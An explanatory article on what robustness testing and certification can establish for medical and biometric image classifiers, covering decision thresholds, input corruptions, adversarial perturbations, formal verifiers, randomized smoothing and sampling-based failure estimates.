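# Robustness testing of biometric and medical image classifiers: what it can and cannot certify

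## Classifiers, perturbations and the two meanings of "certify"

Robustness testing checks whether an image classifier still gives correct answers when its input changes in ways that don't change the correct answer. An image classifier is a model that assigns an image to a category ("signs of tuberculosis", "no signs") or accepts or rejects a claimed match between two images. Hospitals use medical classifiers to read X-rays, eye photographs and tissue slides. Biometric classifiers compare bodily traits such as faces, fingerprints and irises to confirm or discover who someone is. Both kinds can score well on clean laboratory images but much worse on blurred photographs, on images from an unfamiliar scanner, or when someone tries to fool them.

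Developers, researchers and regulators cite very different kinds of evidence for robustness: mathematical proofs, failure rates estimated from random samples, scores on artificially degraded images, staged attacks, trials at new hospitals, records from actual use, and official approvals. More than one of these is called "certification". The question throughout is which evidence supports which claim about a system in use at a particular clinic or border gate. The terms needed to answer it are easiest to introduce by following two images from sensor to decision.

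### From sensor to decision

To take a chest X-ray, a radiographer positions the patient in front of a digital detector and sends a short pulse of X-rays through the chest. The detector converts the X-rays that reach it into a grid of brightness values. The machine's software adjusts contrast and sharpness, and the hospital network stores the file, sometimes compressed. A classifier then reduces the image to a single score, which in most commercial tuberculosis products ranges from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, according to *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*. The system reports disease when the score is above a set value, called the decision threshold.

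Unwanted changes can enter the image at each of these steps. A low radiation dose makes the picture grainy, a patient who breathes at the wrong moment blurs it, and heavy compression removes fine detail. A new detector or an update to the processing software changes the look of every later image. *Strategies to Improve the Robustness and Generalizability of Deep Learning Segmentation* (Tran, Zeevi and Payabvash, 2025) lists scanner type, scanning protocol, patient positioning, artefacts and noise as the usual sources of variation in medical images. To alter the pixels, an attacker would need access to the file between the machine and the classifier.

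A passport gate compares a reference photograph from the passport's chip with a live one taken by a camera. Software finds and aligns the face in each image, and a neural network converts each face into a template, a list of numbers that represents it. Comparing the two templates gives a similarity score, and the gate opens if the score clears the threshold. These steps follow the account of Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes a "capture envelope" within which the method works: limits on pose, lighting, expression, resolution, blur, compression and several other factors.

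Border photographs can fall outside that envelope. In its 2019 study of demographic effects, NIST noted that visa photographs comply well with capture standards but border-crossing photographs do not, because officers have little time and no control over the surroundings. In NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, NIST fingerprint researcher Greg Fiumara describes how airport kiosks repeatedly failed to match him to his passport picture until he moved to one in a corner, where less light reflected off his shaved head.

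Attackers have more options at the gate than in the hospital. They can hold up a photograph or wear a mask in front of the camera (a presentation attack). They can also use a hacked device to inject a false picture into the connection behind the camera. If a country accepts photographs that applicants supply, an accomplice can submit a morph, a blend of two faces that resembles both people, long before the journey. Either person may then match the passport.

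Many systems also check image quality first and refuse to answer when it is too poor. The share of inputs they refuse is the rejection rate, and an accuracy figure means little without it. In *State of the Art in Biometrics*, Grother, Ngan and Watson compare border cameras with and without a quality check. The camera with the check fails to capture some travellers, but then misses fewer true matches than the one that accepts every image. Across 22 studies of software that reads eye images in *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology*, the share of usable images ranged from 44.6% to 100%.

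### Error rates and the decision threshold

Medicine and biometrics use different measures for the same two kinds of error. In diagnosis, sensitivity is the share of ill people the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. In one-to-one face comparison, the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs the system rejects, and the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs it accepts.

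Suppose a classifier scores ten chest X-rays (the numbers are invented). The five patients with tuberculosis get 0.92, 0.81, 0.66, 0.48 and 0.30. The five without it get 0.71, 0.44, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10. The same numbers could be similarity scores, with five same-person pairs in place of the patients with tuberculosis and five different-person pairs in place of those without it.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | False non-match rate | False match rate |
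|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 40% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The model is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold detects more ill patients but also flags more healthy ones; at the gate, it delays fewer honest travellers but admits more impostors. The best row depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and people in both fields describe the choice as a policy. In Grother's account, the system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of tuberculosis software, calls the choice a "resource-allocation policy" because every extra alarm uses up a laboratory test. Some buyers cannot choose the threshold. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* tested two commercial products at their makers' default settings because the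 researchers could not get scores and adjustable thresholds for both.

Medical papers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. As Bujang (2026) explains in *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)*, the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. In the example, there are 25 ways to pair an ill patient with a healthy one, and the ill patient scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.80 in every row of the table. A real tuberculosis model in *Validating the effectiveness of an AI algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* had an AUC of 0.719 but found 16.6% of cases at one threshold and 61.2% at another.

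Suppose a new detector adds 0.07 to all ten scores. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.80. But at the old threshold of 0.50, sensitivity rises from 60% to 80% and specificity drops from 80% to 60%, which doubles the clinic's false alarms. A robustness test that compared only AUC would not detect this change. Software updates can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of two versions of one product in which keeping the old threshold after the update cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%.

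Calculating the number of errors from error rates also requires knowing the population. If 10 out of 1,000 people are ill, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 9 ill people and 99 healthy ones.

Database search has its own version of this effect. When police search for an unknown face, the system compares it with everyone enrolled, and two further rates apply. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return a match anyway. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in it that miss them. If a search is simply $N$ separate comparisons, then, as NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out,

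$$FPIR = 1-(1-FMR)^N$$

which is close to $N \times FMR$ while that product is small. Fiumara suggests one false match in 10,000 as reasonable for unlocking a phone. In a database of 10,000 people, the same rate would produce a false match in about 63% of searches for someone who is not there. At one in a million it would be about 1%. The formula fits most search algorithms but not all: a significant minority work differently, and some of those hold the false positive rate steady as the database grows. For them only a search trial gives the answer.

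### Three ways an input can change

An input perturbation is any change to the input that leaves the correct answer the same. A corruption is a perturbation that nobody intends as an attack, such as noise, blur, compression or a change in brightness. Grain in a low-dose X-ray is a medical example, and underexposure is a biometric one. Grother and colleagues point out that many cameras store only 256 levels of brightness, which can leave a dark-skinned face with too little detail for the algorithm to use, so the comparison fails. Corruptions can also create a risk of false matches. Grother shows that pictures of different people can get high similarity scores when a face image is shrunk to 32 by 24 pixels.

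An adversarial perturbation is one that somebody chooses on purpose to make the classifier err. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) gives the usual formal version. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$, find the altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } d(x',x) \quad \text{subject to } f(x') \neq f(x)$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance between images. In words, this is the smallest change that flips the label. The formula does not actually require the correct answer to stay the same; a small distance stands in for that, and how well it does so depends on the choice of $d$. In medicine, researchers have altered digital slides of kidney tissue in this way to mislead a cancer classifier. In biometrics, the person in front of the camera can do the altering. Grother's term "evasion" covers someone who changes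 their appearance so as not to match an earlier photograph. They are still the same person, so the correct answer has not moved. (Morphs fit the definition badly. A passport photograph that blends two people has no single correct owner.)

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it meets in use. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes a tuberculosis classifier that its developers trained on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and then tested on American ones. NIST (2021) added face recognition tests that search a database of near-standard portraits for matches to photographs from airport immigration lanes. Outsiders can't easily tell how big a shift that is for a given product, because vendors seldom disclose their training data.

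Corruption and distribution shift are worth separating because they allow different comparisons, although much of the literature, including Tamponi and colleagues, groups them as "natural" robustness. A corrupted image has a clean original, so one can compare the two and check whether the label changed. The American and Chinese X-rays show different patients, on different machines, with a different mix of diseases, so one can only compare performance on the two groups. Any method that needs a starting image and a set of changes around it, as a mathematical proof does, will have trouble even defining robustness to a new hospital. A new scanner is an intermediate case, because the same patient could in principle be imaged on both the old and new machines.

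### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and that a usable claim must specify which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system has to withstand ("robustness to what"). Given these, the claim must also specify how much loss of performance is tolerable, which they expect to be less where the stakes are higher, as in clinical decisions. They paraphrase an international technical report on neural networks that treats robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, a standard no classifier could meet.

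The kidney and tuberculosis studies both test neural networks that detect disease in images, and both report AUC before and after a change. The kidney study used six kinds of deliberate attack, while the tuberculosis study used a change of country. Good results against the attacks would give a hospital in another country almost no reason for confidence, and a network that did well after the change of country would not have been shown to resist tampering.

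The question of which measure is robust deserves as much care as what it is robust to, but tends to get less. AUC was fully robust to the detector that added 0.07 to every score, but specificity was not robust at all. At the gate, a test of thumbnail images that counted only false non-matches could miss the rise in false matches, which a border agency presumably fears more. A checkable claim that answers both questions might be that, at the threshold this clinic uses, sensitivity falls by no more than two percentage points when the network compresses images to a stated level.

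### Two kinds of certificate

A robustness certificate is a proof about a model and an input. *A.I. Robustness* (2022) defines certified robustness as a guarantee of stable classification for any input within a certain range. Written out, for a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and a stated set $S(x)$ of altered versions of that image,

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x)$$

The set might contain, for example, every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. The guarantee holds for every image in the set, which no amount of testing can establish. But it covers only one X-ray, so the next patient's needs a new proof, and it does not cover changes outside the set. It also guarantees only that the predicted label stays the same, so a classifier that misses a tumour in the original image can be certified to miss it in every image in the set.

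In a conformity certificate, an authorised body states that a product meets a standard or a law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, provides for a conformity assessment of high-risk systems that leads to the CE marking. Such a statement covers the whole product, wherever the maker sells it, and its content depends on what the standard requires. The Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness but, as Tamponi and colleagues note, gives no metrics or acceptable limits. A product could therefore carry the marking even if nobody had proved anything about its robustness on any image, and a research model with thousands of such proofs could still lack approval for use on patients.

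Test results are different from both kinds of certification. Grother's slides state that NIST's face benchmarks are not certification, even though an independent laboratory measures vendors' algorithms on images the vendors have never had access to. A hospital manager who reads "certified robust" in a brochure therefore needs to find out whether the claim rests on a proof or on a certification body's assessment. For a proof, the manager needs to know which changes it covers and the share of test images for which it succeeded. For an assessment, the manager needs the name of the standard and the evidence that the body examined.

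## Mathematical proofs that a prediction will not change

Most classifiers give each category a score and predict the category with the highest one, so the proof behind a robustness certificate has to compare scores. If the network labels the original image $x$ as category $y$, it is locally robust on the set $S(x)$ of altered images when

$$f_y(x') > f_j(x') \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x) \text{ and every category } j \neq y$$

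where $f_j(x')$ is the score of category $j$ for the altered image. "Local" means that the statement concerns the surroundings of one image. The set researchers use most is the pixelwise ball of size $\varepsilon$, which lets each pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$.

Such a set usually contains too many images to test one by one. In a 28 by 28 greyscale image, even letting each pixel stay the same or change by one grey level in either direction gives $3^{784}$ images, a number with 375 digits. A verifier (a program that attempts these proofs) therefore searches for a violation, an image in $S(x)$ for which some other category scores at least as high as $y$. It returns "counterexample" if it finds one, "robust" if it proves that none exists, and "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method is too coarse to decide.

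### How a verifier reaches a verdict

Take an invented network that looks at only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal to 0.5 in the original image. It computes

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2), \qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1), \qquad m=0.3-h_1-h_2$$

and reports disease when $m$ is positive. The two $h$ units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. For the original image, $m$ is 0.3.

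Let each pixel move by up to 0.1, so that both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Bound propagation pushes these ranges through the network one layer at a time. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 0.2, and $m$ is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the prediction stays the same. But it is looser than necessary, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ can't both be 0.2. If the first pixel is at least as bright as the second, $h_2$ is zero and $m$ is at least 0.1. Otherwise, $h_1$ is zero and $m$ is again at least 0.1, so the verdict is "robust". If each pixel can move by up to 0.2, the same split finds a counterexample, since pixels of 0.7 and 0.3 give $m$ = −0.1. A verifier that stopped at the first bound would answer "unknown" in both cases.

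Constraint solvers such as Marabou write the network as a system of linear equations plus one either-or condition for each ReLU, add the condition that another category scores highest, and search for numbers that satisfy all of it. Once the solver has chosen a case for each ReLU, the remaining problem is linear. If every combination of cases leads to a contradiction, no violation exists. But $k$ undecided ReLUs allow up to $2^k$ combinations, so on larger networks the solver often runs out of time before it reaches an answer.

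The verifier α,β-CROWN first bounds each unit between straight lines, which keeps some of the connection between $h_1$ and $h_2$ that fixed ranges lose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the method. The program adjusts the bounds step by step to make them as tight as it can (the α part). Where they are still too loose, it splits units into cases and uses each case's condition to tighten the bounds (the β part). A graphics processor does much of this work in parallel.

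### Network size and certified accuracy

The competition runs every tool on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit, and a wrong verdict costs 150 points where a right one earns 10. α,β-CROWN won in 2026 and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Many of those have nothing to do with images. Its results on four of the image benchmarks give a better idea of scale:

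| Network and images | Parameters | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks, 32 by 32 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Residual network, 64 by 64 photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Vision transformers, 32 by 32 photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| VGG16, 224 by 224 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

"Settled" includes counterexamples as well as proofs. The first three rows somewhat understate the tool's performance, because these benchmarks exclude images that a simpler version of the method could already verify. The last row overstates its performance, because there were only 18 problems and some of them let only a single pixel change. The transformer row shows that architecture matters as much as size, since these networks are tiny and still had their number of layers reduced to make verification possible at all.

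A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. On the transformers, ACT answered "robust" for all 200 images, while no other tool did so for more than 123. ACT may have been right, but the competition results can't confirm this because the proposers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten penalised answers. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which placed second, gave none; its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose requiring tools to output a proof of each "robust" verdict. They also point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round, so the result for a case very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

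Researchers summarise proofs over a whole test set as certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. Konstantin Kaulen contributed six networks to the competition. He built them with certified training, which computes bounds during training and adjusts the network to keep them tight. One network classified 83.5% of 10,000 small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% against changes of 2 grey levels per pixel. Another, tested against changes of 8 levels, had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. A wider version of the first network had higher ordinary accuracy (85.4%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3%). However, 14.3% of its proofs were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds, so the share of images it classifies both correctly and robustly could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

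An average like this hides differences between images. Bosman, Berger and colleagues instead study how the critical $\varepsilon$, the size of change up to which an image's label stays the same, is distributed across images. This would be more useful to a clinic because it identifies the patients whose result could change if pixel values shifted by only a few grey levels.

### Randomized smoothing

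Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid looking inside the network at all. Earlier researchers had proposed the technique; Cohen and colleagues proved the exact size of its guarantee. From any classifier $f$ they build a new one, $g$, which adds random noise to the image many times, lets $f$ classify every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. The noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently for each number in the image. If at least a share $\underline{p_A}$ of noisy copies gets the winning label, and that share is above one half, then $g$ gives the same label to every image within the distance

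$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. For 0.99, it gives 2.33. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number.

The formula follows from the worst case. Suppose 99% of the noisy copies are labelled "disease". The shift needed to flip the majority is smallest when the other 1% all lie on one side, behind a flat boundary. Because the noise follows a bell curve, that boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the original image. Shifting the image by that distance puts it on the boundary, where half the noisy copies fall on each side. Any smaller shift leaves "disease" in the majority. With $\sigma$ = 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the radius is about 0.58.

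Nobody can compute the share exactly, so the method estimates it. In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its share. The chance that unlucky noise samples would make the certified radius too large was at most 0.1%. A correct certificate covers every image within the radius, whereas probabilistic robustness concerns only how often a random perturbation changes the prediction.

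On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers ordinary accuracy. The classifier used at radius 0.5 got 67% of clean photographs right, while the one used at 3.0 got only 44%. Even noise with $\sigma$ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels out of 255. In a medical image, noise that strong might hide a faint lesion as well as the attack.

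The guarantee also applies only to $g$. A hospital that buys a network with a smoothing certificate and runs it once on each clean image is using $f$, which the certificate does not cover. To use $g$, it must classify many noisy copies of each image and accept no answer when no label wins clearly enough. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and 12% of images got no answer, compared with 1% when 10,000 copies were used. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time that prediction and certification take the method's main weakness. Hardware has improved since 2019, but a screening programme would still have to count unanswered images in its rejection rate.

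### A brightness shift measured against the radius

Whether a radius of 0.58 is large depends on the change one has in mind. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If the exposure is slightly off and each of them rises by 5 grey levels out of 255, the length of the change is

$$\frac{5}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 7.6$$

which is some 13 times the radius. Worked backwards, 0.58 covers a uniform shift of about 0.4 grey levels, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

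Increasing the noise doesn't close the gap. With 100,000 noisy copies, the method can certify a radius of at most about 3.8 times $\sigma$, even if all the copies get the same label. At $\sigma$ = 1.0, the strongest noise in the ImageNet results above, the limit is about 3.8, half the radius a 5-level shift requires.

The classifier may still give the same prediction after a 5-level shift, but the certificate doesn't cover that case. Asking for a ball of radius 7.6 would not be sensible, because it would also contain images in which someone had altered a patch of 30 by 30 pixels by 37 grey levels. That might be enough to add or remove a small lesion, which would change the correct answer, so the prediction should change too. In a round ball, a faint change everywhere counts as being as large as a strong change in one spot, although the two are very different in medicine.

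*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian noise certifies only round balls and describes attempts to stretch them. In principle, one could add much more noise in the direction that brightens all pixels than in other directions. *Position* (2025) points out that standard smoothing still covers only additive changes. A change that moves the picture, such as a small rotation, is therefore measured only by the pixel differences it causes, which can be large.

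### Verifying small medical classifiers

In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam used verifiers to test classifiers against changes in brightness. The images were chest X-rays with and without pneumonia and photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. They used two network designs, one with two hidden layers of 128 units and one with two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer. Accuracy on clean images was about 83% for the X-rays and 69% to 71% for the skin photographs. For each configuration, they ran both Marabou and α,β-CROWN on 20 correctly classified images.

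DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam compared the pixelwise ball with a brightness shift, which adds the same amount, between $-b$ and $b$, to every pixel. The brightness shift produced far more counterexamples. For the convolutional network on X-rays, it produced 23 and the pixelwise ball produced one, counting each image once per verifier. They conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than pixelwise noise does.

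The comparison can't support that. A brightness shift of at most $b$ changes no pixel by more than $b$, so every image it produces lies inside the pixelwise ball of size $b$, as the paper states. At equal size, the ball therefore contains every brightness counterexample and usually others. In the two-pixel network above, a pixelwise change of 0.2 flips the label, but brightening both pixels equally never does, because their difference stays zero. The paper used pixelwise balls of 1 to 5 grey levels but brightness shifts of 5 and 10, so the larger shifts alone may explain the extra counterexamples.

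The paper's counts are also inconsistent. The text gives 416 robust verdicts, 145 counterexamples and 79 unknowns across all 640 runs, while the table comparing the two tools adds up to 406, 160 and 74. With only 20 such small images per configuration, the study is best read as an illustration of how one would verify a medical classifier.

The comparison table illustrates the risk of ignoring "unknown" results. Marabou failed to decide 71 cases within its limit of 120 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of them, and 62 of those were counterexamples. Counting only the cases Marabou decided, the networks were robust 80% of the time, while the figure from α,β-CROWN is 65%. The undecided cases were mostly non-robust, at least here, so a certified share should always be calculated over all the images.

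Larger medical applications are at an early stage, and researchers have recently begun to explore certified robustness in medical imaging, according to *CalCErt* (2026). That paper examines whether a classifier's stated confidence stays trustworthy under attack, which matters because the confidence can change even when the label does not. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies smoothing to networks that outline organs or lesions pixel by pixel. In *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation*, Stuart (2025) bounds the outputs of networks that do the same in three dimensions. Stuart reports that a straightforward implementation scales poorly because medical scans contain so many numbers, and uses graphics processors to address this.

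### Scanner artefacts, blur and rotation

A verifier needs $S(x)$ in a form it can compute with, and the easiest is a separate range for every pixel. *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial from VeriVITAL, which develops a verification tool, applies this to realistic artefacts. One is the bias field in magnetic resonance imaging, a smooth drift in brightness caused by the uneven sensitivity of the scanner's coils. The tutorial works out the darkest and brightest value each pixel could take and gives the verifier these ranges. The ranges don't require the drift to be smooth, so they also allow a dark pixel right next to a bright one. A "robust" verdict is still valid because the enlarged set contains every real bias field, but a counterexample might be an image that no scanner could produce.

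*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a neater solution. For a benchmark of small photographs, the team behind the tool VeriNet added a layer in front of the network to generate the bias field from 16 numbers. The verifier then searches over those 16 numbers instead of thousands of pixels, and every counterexample it finds is a genuine bias field. The same method works for brightness with one number. It also works for blur if the original is mixed with a blurred copy, because each pixel then changes linearly with the proportion of the blurred copy.

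Rotation is harder because pixel values don't change linearly as the image turns. Ladner and colleagues report a benchmark in which a camera moves around an indoor scene. Its designers computed the range of values each pixel could take during a small movement, and the best tools solved 99 of the 100 problems. But the movements are tiny, such as a turn of 0.00025 degrees or a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. Covering a one-degree turn would take about 2,000 such proofs per image, and patients in front of an X-ray detector turn by more than one degree. Another benchmark tests shear, a slanting distortion, by using a second network to generate the distorted images. Six tools solved every problem in it, but the images were handwritten digits, and the proofs cover only the distortions that the second network can generate.

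### Face matching

Face matching needs a different property, because the system computes a similarity between two images and compares it with a threshold. The proof must show that, for every altered photograph in the set, the similarity stays above the threshold for a genuine pair or below it for an impostor.

One way to get there is to build a network whose output can't change quickly. If a change of length $d$ in the photograph alters the similarity by at most $L \times d$, a match with similarity $s$ at threshold $\tau$ is safe for all changes shorter than

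$$\frac{s-\tau}{L}$$

With a similarity of 0.70, a threshold of 0.60 and $L$ = 1, the radius is 0.10. If the border agency raises the threshold to 0.65 to keep out more impostors, the radius for this honest traveller halves, while the radius for each rejected impostor grows. A certificate for a matcher therefore holds at only one threshold. The same is true of a disease classifier: a proof that the higher of two probabilities stays higher assumes a threshold of 0.5, so a clinic that uses 0.25 needs another proof. In a database search, the radius depends on the enrolled person who looks most like the traveller, so the radius tends to shrink as the database grows.

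*LipSim* (2023) builds a similarity measure of this slow-changing type for general images, not faces. Given a reference picture and two distorted versions, the measure has to choose which version is closer to the reference. One variant was right in 74.3% of cases, but 31.7% of cases had a certificate at a radius of 36/255 and 7.0% at 108/255. A conventional measure, DreamSim, was right slightly more often (78.5%) but had no certified cases.

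*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) examines a network that takes two face photographs and outputs the probability that they show the same person. For 100 pairs of celebrity photographs at 64 by 64 pixels, the method used a generative network to alter one face in each pair, for example by turning the head. It then computed a lower and an upper limit for the share of altered versions that keep the original verdict. Changes of head orientation seldom flipped the verdict. Limits on a share are more informative than a yes or no because they distinguish a pair that fails for 1% of the changes from one that fails for half. But the faces are far smaller than passport photographs, the fixed cut-off of 0.5 is very different from a threshold chosen for one false match in a million, and again the result covers only the changes that the generator can produce.

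Smoothing has given discouraging results for faces. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applied it to several recognition models and considered changes in appearance that preserve the person's identity. Certified accuracy for these changes was "remarkably low", although most of the attacks tried on the models had failed. The paper infers that stronger attacks could fool them. That may be true, but the low certified accuracy doesn't establish it, because a missing certificate shows only that this method couldn't prove robustness. The models' true robustness lies between their certified accuracy and their accuracy under the attacks tried, and these two figures were far apart.

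### What a proof leaves open

A proof that a prediction will not change can hold for a wrong prediction as well as a correct one. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) constructs misclassified images at the center of a smoothed classifier's certified region. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a test set by counting only correct predictions. In the clinic, nobody knows the correct answer yet, so a certificate attached to a patient's result is no evidence that the result is right.

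*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) observes that researchers mostly verify local robustness, which concerns small changes to a particular image, because robustness over all inputs is harder even to specify. Each proof is certain for its own image, but extending the results to future images requires ordinary statistics. If a verifier certified 20 images out of 20, the share it would certify among similar patients could still be as low as 86% (the lower limit at 95% confidence). That limit doesn't apply if patients at another hospital differ from those tested.

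A clinic could avoid this problem by running the verifier on each new image as it arrives. The received image may be too dark or too grainy, but if the clean version lies within the certified set around it, the classifier gives both the same label, so the defect didn't affect the prediction. Running the verifier would take computing time, and some images would not get a certificate. The clinic would need a fallback for those, such as a repeat exposure or a radiologist.

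Critics' main objection to formal verification is that its proofs don't cover perturbations outside $S(x)$, and the sets that are convenient to verify seldom match what scanners and cameras do. Defenders can answer that this mismatch is shrinking because both the networks and the sets are improving. Certified training produces networks that verifiers can handle, and Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training data, significantly improved the critical $\varepsilon$ values in most cases. Sets with few parameters, such as the 16-parameter bias field, describe real defects and leave the verifier less to search. With such training and such sets, a developer could try to prove that for 95% of test images no exposure error of up to 10 grey levels changes the label, a claim a radiographer would understand.

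Proving robustness to specific defects is a good approach when the defects can be written as formulas, but its benefits are still mostly undemonstrated. Training Kaulen's networks to withstand changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel lowered their ordinary accuracy to 57%. Training against brightness changes alone should lower accuracy much less, because the set of possible changes is much smaller, but DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam used no robust training, so their results can't confirm this. Separate proofs also don't cover combinations of defects. An image certified against both darkening and blur can still be misclassified when it is dark and blurred at once, so the verifier has to search the two together, and every further defect adds at least one more parameter to that search.

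## Estimating failure rates by random sampling

A clinic whose images vary by accident needs to know how often such changes flip a label, which a verifier's counterexample doesn't show. Probabilistic robustness measures this. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, it is

$$PR(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\big]$$

where $\delta$ is a random change to the pixels and $D$ is the distribution it comes from. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the classifier is correct and 0 when it is wrong, so the expectation is the share of random changes that leave the classifier correct. The worst-case measure takes the minimum of the same indicator over all permitted changes, and a single harmful change brings it down to 0.

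A probabilistic robustness figure is meaningful only if the distribution of input changes is stated. The two-pixel network described earlier stops reporting disease when its pixels differ by 0.3 or more. Both pixels start at 0.5 and can move by up to 0.2, so a counterexample exists. If the pixels move independently and every value in the range is equally likely, a random change has a 1 in 16 chance of flipping the label, and the probabilistic robustness is 93.75%. If a random brightness shift moves both pixels by the same amount, the label never flips and the probabilistic robustness is 100%.

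A tester can estimate how often a classifier answers correctly by drawing random changes, running the classifier on each altered image and counting the correct answers. With 10,000 draws, an estimate of 93.75% would usually be within half a percentage point of the true rate. This precision depends on the number of draws, not the number of pixels or layers, so sampling works on networks far too large for a verifier.

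### Finding rare failures

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) gave the earliest formal treatment in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They argue that most applications tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below an acceptable level. Their difficulty was that a million draws will probably not include a failure with a probability of one in a billion.

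Multi-level splitting estimates the probability of rare failures. Physicists devised it to estimate how many particles pass through a shield. The program draws 10,000 altered images and ranks them by how close each comes to changing the label. It keeps the closest tenth, copies them until it has 10,000 again, and moves each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the image further from a label change than the cutoff for that tenth. It then repeats the process with the new images. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth, so if the program reaches failures after six rounds, it estimates their probability at about one in a million.

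Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had shown that violations exist for 172 of 500 properties. Plain sampling with ten billion draws found no violation for the eight properties whose violations were rarest. Splitting found violations for all 172, typically in about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters.

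If splitting finds no violation, it shows only that the probability of a violation is probably below a preset minimum. Webb and colleagues accept that their measure may not suit cases with a capable adversary. An attacker needs to find only one harmful change, and such changes can be so rare that random sampling never finds them.

### Which images and which noise

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compare training methods by their effect on probabilistic robustness, using 229 models and seven collections of everyday images and digits. For one network design on small photographs, ordinary training and a standard form of adversarial training gave these results under uniform random noise:

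| Training | Correct on clean images | Of those, still correct with noise up to 8 grey levels | Of those, still correct with noise up to 31 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

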